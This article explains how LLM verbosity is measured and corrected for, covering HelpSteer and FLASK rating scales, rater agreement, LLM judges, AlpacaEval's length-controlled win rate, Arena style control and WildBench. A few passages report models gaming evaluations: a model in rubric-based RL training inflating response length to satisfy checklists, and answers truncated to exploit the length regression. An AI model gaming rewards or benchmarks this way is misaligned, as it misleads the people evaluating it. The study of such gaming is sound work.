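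ConCISE is also better suited to finding repetition than irrelevance. The padded Berlin answer from earlier has 30 words. A compressor that has to preserve its meaning might cut it by 50%, to the 15 words "The Berlin Wall, which long divided the city, fell in 1989, an important historical moment." The six-word answer that the user needed is 80% shorter than the padded one, but it omits some of the information in the padded answer. Borisov and colleagues similarly object that ConCISE uses the original answer as its reference, whatever the question required.

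It is also hard to verify that a shortened answer has lost nothing. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a model rewrote solutions to competition mathematics problems as succinctly as possible. The rewrites were 3.6 times shorter, which left 72% less text to read. The researchers also measured the size of each text after lossless compression, which uses a language model's predictions to store predictable phrases such as "Let us consider" in very little space. The compressed rewrites were only about 40% smaller than the compressed originals, and this figure is closer to how much information was lost.

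In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) similarly define verbosity compensation as writing a response that one could compress without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. They asked 14 models questions whose correct answers have at most three words, and told the models to use a single phrase if possible. But their score is simply the percentage of responses longer than three tokens.

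This is easy to compute, but it works only for questions of this kind, and it ignores how much too long a response is. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." counts as verbose, and so does a 400-token essay on the Cold War. A correct two-word name could also count as verbose if the tokenizer splits it into four pieces. The score is best read as how often a model fails to follow a strict request for brevity, so it isn't comparable with YapBench, whose prompts contain no such request.

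The paper's headline figures also mix results on single datasets with averages over five. According to the abstract, handing verbose responses to a stronger model reduced the Mistral model's rate from 63.81% to 16.16% on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. In the results table, the reduced rate on Qasper is 16.60%, and 16.16% is the average over all five datasets. The table lists Mistral's five-dataset average without the method as 74.19%, but the five entries in that row average 53.63%. The improvement is therefore from 63.81% to 16.60% on Qasper, or from 53.63% to 16.16% overall. The abstract also gives GPT-4's rate as 50.40%, but this is GPT-4o's result on its worst dataset, and its average over the five is 29.39%.

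## What do ratings of conciseness measure?

YapBench can measure unnecessary text because its questions have obvious minimal answers. Most requests have no such answer to compare against, so researchers often ask a person or an LLM judge to score how concise or wordy a response is. These ratings can also catch padding that a word count misses, because the rater has read the question.

Unfortunately, rating scales differ in range and direction, and in what earns a good score. Raters also disagree with each other quite often.

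### The HelpSteer scale

HelpSteer is a series of datasets from Nvidia in which people rate responses on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a verbosity scale from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prints a guideline that numbers the scale from 1 to 5, with almost the same descriptions.

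| HelpSteer3 | Earlier datasets | Label | The response is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Succinct | as short as it can be, with nothing the prompt didn't ask for |
| 2 | 1 | Pretty short | on the short side, but words or details could still go |
| 3 | 2 | Intermediate length | neither long nor short for what the prompt asks |
| 4 | 3 | Moderately long | on the long side, but not yet fully detailed or rambling |
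| 5 | 4 | Verbose | particularly long, wordy or detailed for what the prompt asks |

A verbosity of 2 therefore means "pretty short" in HelpSteer3 and average length in the earlier datasets.

Raters judge length against the request, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. If someone asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, but a response that also restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. Raters also judge the response as a whole, so a very long list usually counts as verbose even if every item is brief.

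Good and bad responses can both fall at either end of this scale. Under the HelpSteer3 guideline, a wrong answer can still be succinct, so "1990" would get a 1 for the Berlin question. A response can get a 5 for repeating itself or for "rich and insightful detail". In an example from the original HelpSteer guideline, the most succinct response is the worst. The task is to summarize a paragraph about blue light in two sentences. One response just copies the paragraph's first sentence and gets 1 for verbosity and 0 for helpfulness. Two proper summaries, of 39 and 41 words, get 2 for verbosity and the full 4 for helpfulness.

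The best verbosity score to request also changed from one dataset to the next. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 both trained models on responses labeled with their ratings, so that a user could later request a particular score. HelpSteer requested a verbosity of 4 by default. The responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset were about three times as long, and that paper got better results by requesting a 2.

For this reason, some researchers leave verbosity out when they compute quality. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, have an LLM judge score the five HelpSteer2 attributes on yet another range, 0 to 9. Their quality score averages helpfulness, correctness and coherence, because they consider verbosity a description of the response rather than a merit. (Some reward models do give it a negative weight.)

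HelpSteer3's annotators also chose the better of two responses, and in most cases their verbosity ratings were not supposed to affect this choice. They were told to count irrelevant detail against coherence and missing information against correctness, and to slightly prefer the shorter response only if the two were otherwise tied. Even so, 31% of their written justifications contain words such as "concise", "longer" or "detailed". Annotators who praised detail may have been thinking of completeness, but length probably came up more often than it would have if they had used it only to break ties.

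### Scales that reward conciseness

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scores responses from 1 to 5 on skills such as factuality, readability and conciseness. For conciseness, a response gets a 1 if it has so much redundant or unnecessary information that it needs a complete rewrite, a 3 if it is somewhat concise but needs some edits, and a 5 if it is "optimally concise".

Subtracting a score from 6 converts between FLASK and HelpSteer3 for only some responses. Suppose a student asks for two pages on why the Berlin Wall fell and gets two pages without a wasted sentence. The response should get a 5 under FLASK's wording but a 3 under HelpSteer3's, because it is neither long nor short for what the student asked. Subtracting the HelpSteer3 score from 6 gives 3 instead of 5.

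FLASK's conciseness scale does not penalize a response for leaving things out. Omissions count against a separate score, completeness. The top completeness score requires "as much detail as possible" and several examples, so extra text can raise completeness while lowering conciseness. With GPT-4 as the judge, Google's Bard had the lowest conciseness of eight models, at 3.69, but its completeness of 3.92 was above GPT-3.5's 3.79. Bard could therefore look better or worse than GPT-3.5 depending on which of the two scores a paper reported.

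The average also covers only the prompts for which GPT-4 picked conciseness as one of the three most important of FLASK's 12 skills. A model could pad its answers to all the other prompts without lowering its conciseness score. The choice of prompts may matter a lot, since Bard had the highest conciseness score of the eight models, 4.75, on the 89 hardest prompts. But conciseness was scored on only some of those 89, so this could easily be chance.

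Other rubrics include brevity in a score for overall quality. In HelpSteer3, a perfectly helpful response has to be "to the point without any unnecessary information", so someone who sees a 4 for helpfulness can't tell whether the response lost a point for padding or for a small error. Ye and colleagues compare their method with a prompt for overall quality that doesn't mention brevity and, like the MT-Bench instructions, counts level of detail as a merit.

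Checklists can favor long answers as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses tended to satisfy more of the checklist items that ask for some piece of content, while success on items that ask for something to be absent was essentially unrelated to length. This is only a correlation, but a checklist made up mostly of things to include does little to penalize extra length.

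Here are plausible ratings for the two Berlin answers, with the wrong answer "1990" added:

| Scale | A high score means | Short answer | Padded answer | "1990" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 verbosity, 1–5 | more verbose | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity, 0–4 | more verbose | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same attribute, 0–9 | more verbose | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| FLASK conciseness, 1–5 | more concise | 5 | 1 | 5 |
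| HelpSteer3 helpfulness, 1–5 | more helpful | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Other raters could reasonably differ by a point or so. The short answer restates the question, so a strict rater might give it a 2 on the HelpSteer3 scale. Averaging the scores across scales would make no sense. For example, HelpSteer3 verbosity and FLASK conciseness both run from 1 to 5, and the average of the two is 3 for all three answers. Sorting by raw score doesn't work either, because the padded answer scores highest on the three verbosity scales and lowest on FLASK's conciseness scale.

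### Do people agree with each other?

People agree only moderately about verbosity, and much less than they do about overall helpfulness. HelpSteer2 had at least three people rate each response and measured their agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighting penalizes large disagreements most. The table shows how agreement changed as the data was cleaned up.

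| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines, but the researchers also kept only the three ratings of each response that agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. They and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations. A research team that recruits a few people and keeps every rating should probably expect a kappa closer to 0.34 than to 0.55. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.89 measures agreement on preferences between two responses, so it isn't evidence that its verbosity ratings are reliable.

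In FLASK, three people rated each response to 200 prompts. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for conciseness and 0.73 for logical correctness.

A low agreement score can also come from a lack of variety in the responses. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three annotators had an alpha of only 0.11 on conciseness, although 91% of their ratings were within a point of each other. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of scores. If nearly every response gets a 4, raters will agree most of the time by chance, and alpha discounts agreement expected by chance. The annotators may therefore have had similar standards, but their ratings still couldn't reliably show which responses were more concise.

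### Do the ratings follow length?

Verbosity ratings reflect length to some extent, but the HelpSteer papers give only indirect evidence of this. From the first HelpSteer dataset to the second, the average response tripled in length, from 497 to 1,493 characters, while average verbosity rose by only about half a point, from 1.53 to 2.00 on a 0–4 scale.

A rating that depends on the request doesn't have to rise in step with length. The first dataset contains many tasks such as summarization, while the second consists mostly of ordinary conversations, which may call for longer answers. The raters could also have become used to longer responses. The correlation between verbosity and length for similar prompts would help separate these explanations. HelpSteer2 instead reports how each correlates with helpfulness, and both correlations are close to zero (0.06 for verbosity and 0.08 for length).

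The ratings carry some information about length. When HelpSteer raised the verbosity score it requested from a model trained on them, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. But this experiment can't show whether the ratings also distinguish padding from useful detail.

The first paper uses "verbosity" for two different measures. In the dataset, it is a rating of how verbose a response is relative to the request, but in the evaluation of the trained models, it is the mean number of characters per response. A model can become "more verbose" in the second sense just by giving fuller answers to questions that need them, so readers have to check which measure a result uses.

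### Can a language model do the rating?

LLM judges are cheap, but their conciseness ratings often differ from people's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 1,163 short summaries of computer code, each rated for conciseness by three people on a 1–5 scale. The table gives each judge's agreement with the median human rating, again as Krippendorff's alpha. The "one person" row compares each person's ratings with the median of the other two.

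| Rater | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| SE-Jury | −0.19 | −0.24 |

The best and worst judges in this table both use GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, several copies of the model write separate assessments and then negotiate a score, while SE-Jury combines the verdicts of several judging strategies. So the method used to get a rating can matter more than the choice of model. Newer models weren't reliably better, since GPT-4-turbo's ratings agreed with people's more than GPT-5.5's did in both languages.

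Disagreement among people doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.5's alpha was still −0.06 on Java summaries to which all three people gave the same score. However, alpha also falls if a judge is harsher than people, even if it ranks the summaries in the same order as people do. Some of these judges may therefore rank summaries better than the table suggests. That would help a researcher who uses one judge throughout, but not a reader comparing average scores from two papers with different judges.

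Judges seem to agree much more when they compare two responses. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.93 between LLM judges on verbosity, and the agreement is almost as high on pairs where the judges picked opposite winners. They apparently rate the difference in verbosity similarly even when they disagree about which response is better. This doesn't prove that they can recognize padding, because judges that all relied on length would also agree.

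Averages over many responses are more trustworthy than single ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a panel of LLM judges rated the verbosity of 300 responses. Their agreement on individual responses was moderate (0.45, where 1 is perfect), even though the researchers had chosen responses with a wide spread of scores, which tends to raise this number. The judges' average ratings for each model approximated the human averages well. Averaging reduces random errors, but not a bias that affects every rating.

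Even a single judge may give the same response different ratings. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the same responses three times, with some randomness in its output, its agreement with itself on conciseness was 0.66. For verbosity, such variation doesn't seem to predict which responses people would disagree about. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a model's possible ratings with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses. The two were weakly correlated for helpfulness and uncorrelated for verbosity.

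A judge's agreement with people also depends on who those people are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each group's combined ratings were reliable. The study wasn't specifically about conciseness, but conciseness ratings are probably at least as sensitive to the choice of people, because a beginner may need an explanation that an expert finds unnecessary.

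## How does a length-controlled win rate work?

Conciseness ratings are noisy, and judges told to ignore length may still favor longer answers. Another option is to let the judge pick the response it prefers and then correct the result for length statistically. The best-known correction is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which many papers on preference training report alongside the ordinary ("raw") win rate. Dubois and colleagues designed it to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

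### The regression

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a judge gives the probability that the model's response is better than the baseline's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Both the judge and the baseline are based on GPT-4 Turbo.

The correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\mathrm{std}(L_m - L_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

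Here $m$ is the model, $b$ is the baseline, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

- The model term is how much better or worse the model is than the baseline, apart from length and the particular instruction.
- The length term depends on how much longer the model's response is, $L_m - L_b$. Dividing by the standard deviation of these differences puts them on a common scale, and the tanh function makes the effect level off. A response that is one standard deviation longer gets a value of 0.76, two standard deviations give 0.96, and nothing can exceed 1. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length goes along with winning for this model.
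- The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others. Each instruction $x$ has a difficulty $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ is how strongly a model's results depend on it. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

To get the controlled win rate, one fits the regression, sets the length term to zero for every instruction, and averages the predictions:

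$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.5, the length coefficient is 1, and the instruction term is zero. The table shows the predictions for three versions of a model that differ only in response length.

| | One standard deviation shorter | Same length | One standard deviation longer |
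|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Length term | −0.76 | 0 | +0.76 |
| Sum | −1.26 | −0.5 | +0.26 |
| Raw win rate | 22% | 38% | 56% |
| Controlled win rate | 38% | 38% | 38% |

The short version loses badly to the baseline on raw win rate and the long version beats it, but all three versions have the same length-controlled win rate.

A length-controlled win rate still has the basic properties of a win rate. It lies between 0% and 100%, the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline changes a score of 38% to 62%. Dubois and colleagues wanted to keep these properties, which simpler corrections such as dividing by length generally lose.

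"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" fitted the regression in two stages. It first estimated the difficulty of each instruction using all of the more than 120 models on the leaderboard. It then kept those difficulties fixed and estimated the other coefficients separately for each model from that model's 805 comparisons, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change any other model's score.

### Deliberately cutting answers short

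The correction creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a model beats the baseline on only a few instructions, with answers about as long as the baseline's. Its developer could keep those answers and cut all the others down to a few characters. The cut answers would lose, but every loss would then come with a very short answer and every win with one of normal length, so the regression can attribute all the losses to length. With the length term set to zero, the regression then predicts that the model would nearly always win.

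Dubois and colleagues guarded against this with regularization, a penalty on large values of the length coefficient. The regression attributes poor performance to the model first and only the remainder to length. They tested the penalty on GPT-4 responses cut in this way. These had a raw win rate of 3.7%, and a controlled win rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty therefore removes more than half of the undeserved gain, but the cut responses still score over three times their raw win rate. For models that nobody had tampered with, the penalty made no noticeable difference.

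Developers have since found other ways to raise the controlled win rate without writing better answers.

### How well does the correction work?

Dubois and colleagues ran several models three times: with the standard prompt, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be concise but still include everything necessary. If a score mostly reflects length, these requests should change it a lot. The table gives the win rates with the two added requests.

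| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the two requests shrinks from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it nearly disappears. But Claude 2.1's gap only shrinks from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's grows slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread with a normalized standard deviation, which falls from about 25% to 10%. Normalizing matters because the correction also raises most of these scores, so a gap of the same size is smaller in proportion.

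Some gap should probably remain even after a perfect correction for length, because a concise response may leave out things the user needed and should then score lower.

Controlling for length also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses without knowing which models wrote them. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the length-controlled one. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

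*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) made a smaller comparison, using Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts and the 14 models for which it had every score. The raw win rate matched that ranking better than the controlled one did, with a rank correlation of 0.960 against 0.924. Among the top six models, the controlled win rate did better, with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.892 against 0.865. With so few models, a couple of swapped places can change these numbers noticeably, so the correction's advantage in matching human rankings is less certain than it appears from the figure of 0.98.

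The effect on individual models can be large. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which the leaderboard lists as gpt4_0613, averaged 1,140 characters per response, against 2,049 for the baseline. Length control raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel, trained with DPO, averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. The Snorkel model was 19 points ahead of GPT-4 on the raw win rate, but the two are almost level on the controlled one.

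Proprietary models generally gained from the correction, and the models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

### What the number does not measure

A length-controlled win rate removes the reward for padding but doesn't penalize it, so it doesn't measure brevity. In the worked example above, the long and short versions of the model get the same score, so a developer couldn't raise the score by shortening the answers.

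Readers cannot work out a model's average response length from the difference between its raw and length-controlled win rates. GPT-4 and Guanaco-7B have almost identical average lengths on the leaderboard, 1,365 and 1,364 characters, but the correction raised GPT-4's win rate by 14.6 points and left Guanaco-7B's at 2.9%. Guanaco-13B averaged 1,774 characters, fewer than the baseline, yet its win rate fell by half a point. The size of the correction depends on each model's own length coefficient as well as on how much it writes. The same shift inside the logistic function also changes a win rate near zero by far fewer points than one near 50%.

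The controlled win rate also doesn't compare a model with its earlier version before preference training. Suppose an SFT model averages 1,000 characters per response and has a controlled win rate of 20%. After preference training, it averages 2,500 characters and scores 30%. The regression suggests that the trained model's answers would be better even at equal length. But users still receive 2.5 times as much text, and the score doesn't measure whether they needed it. Readers need the score and average length from both before and after training to see what changed.

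Scores from different judges aren't comparable either. Dubois and colleagues kept GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and tried three judges. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus, and 34.3% with Mistral Large. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, so a ranking from one judge may well hold with another. But when two papers use different judges, a gap between their scores may come from the judges rather than the models.

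Changing the baseline has a similar effect. If we ignore the instruction term, a model with a model term of −0.5 against GPT-4 Turbo has a controlled win rate of 38%. Against a weaker model whose term is −1.5, its term becomes −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1, which gives a win rate of 73%. Dubois and colleagues use this kind of subtraction to predict the whole leaderboard for any baseline on it. These win rates are predictions from the regression, and no judge has compared the models' responses with those of the new baseline.

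### What if the longer answer is better?

The main objection to controlling for length is that longer answers often contain more of what the user wanted. Suppose someone asks why the Berlin Wall fell. The baseline gives two causes, and the model gives four, all correct and relevant. The judge prefers the model's answer, which is also longer. The regression has a variable for length but none for the number of correct causes, and the length variable would have the same value if the model had added filler instead. If the model tends to win when it writes more, the length coefficient will include part of the effect of the extra causes, and the correction will then remove it.

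In the language of causal inference, Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the judge's choice. A model can influence the choice directly, by writing better answers, or indirectly, by writing longer ones. They set the length term to zero to isolate the direct effect. This works only under some strong assumptions:

- Nothing left out of the regression affects both length and the judge's preference. The extra causes in the Berlin example violate this, because they make the answer longer and better at the same time.
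- One coefficient per model is enough. The regression gives 500 extra characters the same weight whether the user asked for a date or an essay.
- The model's responses are sometimes about as long as the baseline's. If they are all far longer, the tanh is close to 1 for every instruction and the length term is practically a constant. The regression then can't tell a preference for length from a better model, and the penalty on the length coefficient makes it credit the model. So the correction may be weakest for the most long-winded models.

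Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the goal is to compare responses as if they had the same length. They tested it only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* develops the objection by splitting the quality that a judge perceives, and therefore the win rate, into two parts. *Desirability* is the chance that the judge finds the response acceptable, given factors such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and it doesn't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, which the researchers measure as conditional entropy and which tends to grow with length. On this view, judges prefer longer responses mostly because those responses contain more information.

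To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions in different ways and compared these responses with its normal ones. Responses pasted three times were much longer but contained no more information, and they won less than half the time. Responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost, even though they had about the same information mass as the normal responses. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, the win rate rose with the information mass.

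The judge was therefore responding to more than length. But this doesn't show that the extra information was useful, because entropy measures how much information a text contains, whether or not the user wanted it. The study treats relevance as part of desirability, which it doesn't measure separately. A padded answer whose filler is on topic and varied could have a high information mass and still waste the reader's time.

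In the same paper, people compared three kinds of GPT-4 response with AlpacaEval's usual reference. The table shows how often they preferred each kind to the reference, along with the two automatic scores. "Quality enhancement" is a prompt that asks for a richly detailed, relevant and logical response.

| GPT-4's instructions | People | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
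| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rate is within about five points of people's preferences every time, while the length-controlled win rate is off by 7 to 24 points. The researchers conclude that correcting for length after the judge has chosen is inherently flawed.

That conclusion is too strong. GPT-4 wrote all of these responses, including the reference, so if they differed only in length, the controlled win rate should be near 50%, and two of the three scores are. The controlled win rate is an estimate for responses of equal length, whereas people judged the responses at their actual lengths. The results do show that the controlled win rate is a poor guide to which response people will pick. But people can be biased towards length too, so they weren't necessarily right to pick the longer responses.

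### Matching lengths before the comparison

That paper's alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the reference instead of adjusting the score. The researchers had GPT-4 write five references for each instruction: one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each response with the reference from the same range, so a 350-word response is compared with the reference of 200 to 400 words.

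With these references, the automatic win rates came within about a point of people's preferences for all three kinds of response. (The paper prints the difference for the quality enhancement prompt as +1.07, but the automatic score in its own figures is the lower one, so it should be −1.07.) Matching the lengths also changed people's preferences. They chose the concise responses 29.6% of the time, up from 10.8%, and the quality enhancement responses 58.9% of the time, down from 66.7%. Evidently, some of their earlier preference had depended on the difference in length.

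AdapAlpaca avoids the assumptions of the regression, but one of its own weaknesses is that its length ranges are wide, especially at the short end. The lowest range includes the 6-word Berlin answer, the padded 30-word one, and any answer of 190 words. This may be one reason the concise responses still lost about 70% of the time against references of supposedly similar length.

The other weakness is that matching lengths can hide padding. If a model uses 900 words to say what year the Berlin Wall fell, it is compared with a reference that GPT-4 had to stretch to at least 800 words. Both answers are far too long, and the model may well win. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that fitting a reference to a certain length can change its meaning or quality.

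Dubois and colleagues tried two other corrections that AlpacaEval users had suggested. The *length-balanced* win rate is the average of two win rates, one for the instructions on which the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those on which it wrote less. The *length-normalized* win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. (It has nothing to do with length normalization in training, which divides a response's log-probability by its length.)

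| Score | Points gained by cutting answers short | Spread across the three prompts | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |

The length-balanced score is easy to cheat because it gives both groups equal weight, however few instructions one of them contains. If a developer truncates every answer except a handful of good ones that are longer than the baseline's, that handful determines half of the score. The length-normalized score is harder to manipulate this way than the length-controlled one, but it is also harder to interpret because it no longer behaves like a win rate.

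### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now simply called Arena, corrects people's votes in much the same way as AlpacaEval corrects an LLM judge's. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, known as style control. An ordinary Arena score comes from a Bradley–Terry regression in which each model has one coefficient for its strength. Style control adds coefficients for differences in style:

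$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}\Big)$$

Each $\beta$ is a model's strength, and $f_k$ is one of the four style features: length in tokens, or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. The vector $z$ contains the four differences, and $\gamma$ contains their coefficients. The leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

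Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes each difference relative. Before normalization, responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would give both pairs the same value.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, while the largest formatting coefficient, for lists, was 0.031. If the normalized differences have a standard deviation of one, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win about 56% of the time.

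Even so, a style-controlled ranking can differ from a length-controlled one, because controlling for formatting moved some models more than controlling for length did. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, but to 8th when it controlled only for Markdown and to 10th when it controlled for both. Grok-2-mini, by contrast, fell from 6th to 15th with the length control alone and to 18th with both.

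LMSYS warns that the data are observational. Working through a problem step by step, for example, makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy any better than AlpacaEval's can.

The length coefficient also makes AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with Arena harder to interpret. Dubois and colleagues compared the two in early 2024, before style control existed, so the Arena ranking they used still reflected voters' preference for longer answers. The high correlation shows that the length-controlled win rate predicts how people voted, but not that it removed the right amount of length bias.

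Arena still uses style control on parts of its site in 2026, and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. The *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a third-party tracking site, labels the style-controlled version of the text leaderboard from late October 2026 as the default view. The search leaderboard has defaulted to the ordinary score since August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

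The regression has also changed. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. It added one variable to the regression for a bias towards the response on the left and another for the advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore come from different formulas, even if both are labeled style-controlled. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is an open-source package for computing the leaderboards, and its examples include the style-controlled one.

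### WildBench's length margin

Lin and colleagues use a much simpler rule in WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. The judge compares the model's response with a baseline's and chooses one of five verdicts: much better (+1), slightly better (+0.5), tie (0), slightly worse (−0.5) or much worse (−1). If the winning response is only slightly better and is more than $K$ characters longer than the other, the verdict becomes a tie. A much better response keeps its full point at any length. The final score averages the results against three baselines of different strengths.

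This rule needs no regression, and anyone can check it by hand. A long answer can still win if it is clearly better. But the rule depends on the judge to tell "slightly better" from "much better", and length may influence that judgment too.

Lin and colleagues tried several values of $K$ and recommend 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human rankings, but the differences are tiny. Across 14 models, the margin raised the ordinary correlation from 0.973 to 0.976 and lowered the rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.974. These results give little evidence that the margin makes the ranking more accurate. Leaderboard users can also set $K$ themselves, so a WildBench score is incomplete without the value of $K$.

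The paper cites two models as evidence that the benchmark is robust to length bias. Llama 2 70B ranks 33rd and Llama 3 70B ranks 5th, although their responses are almost the same length, about 3,000 characters. This shows that length isn't all that matters to the judge, but a judge with a strong preference for length could produce the same result if one model were clearly better than the other.

### One pair of answers, four corrections

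The corrections also measure differences in length in different ways. The table compares them on two pairs of texts, the two Berlin answers of 159 and 29 characters and two essays of 3,000 and 2,400 characters. It assumes that the judge slightly prefers the longer text in each pair and that the standard deviation for AlpacaEval is 1,000 characters. For simplicity, it uses characters instead of tokens for Arena.

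| Correction | Berlin answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's length variable, after tanh | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Arena's length variable, before normalization | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| WildBench, with $K$ = 500 | the win stands | the win becomes a tie |
| AdapAlpaca | same range | same range |

AlpacaEval and WildBench correct the essays far more than the Berlin answers, because their corrections depend on the number of extra characters. Arena corrects the Berlin answers more, because its correction depends on the proportional difference in length. AdapAlpaca treats both pairs as already matched in length. The padded Berlin answer is more than five times as long as it needs to be, while the longer essay may contain 600 characters of useful detail. A model that pads its answers to simple questions could therefore keep most of the benefit of padding under AlpacaEval's correction but lose much of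 it under Arena's.

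## What does "length-normalized" mean in a training objective?

A length-controlled win rate corrects for length after a model has written its responses. Some training methods adjust for length earlier, in the loss, and papers call these methods "length-normalized". The term usually means that the loss divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens. It describes how training scores a response, not how long the trained model's responses are.

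### Sums and averages

A token's log-probability is never positive, so every extra token lowers the response's total or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the short Berlin answer has 8 tokens and the padded one has 40, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.61, whose logarithm is about −0.5. The total is then about −4 for the short answer and −20 for the padded one, but the average per token is about −0.5 for both. Dividing by length therefore removes the longer answer's disadvantage.

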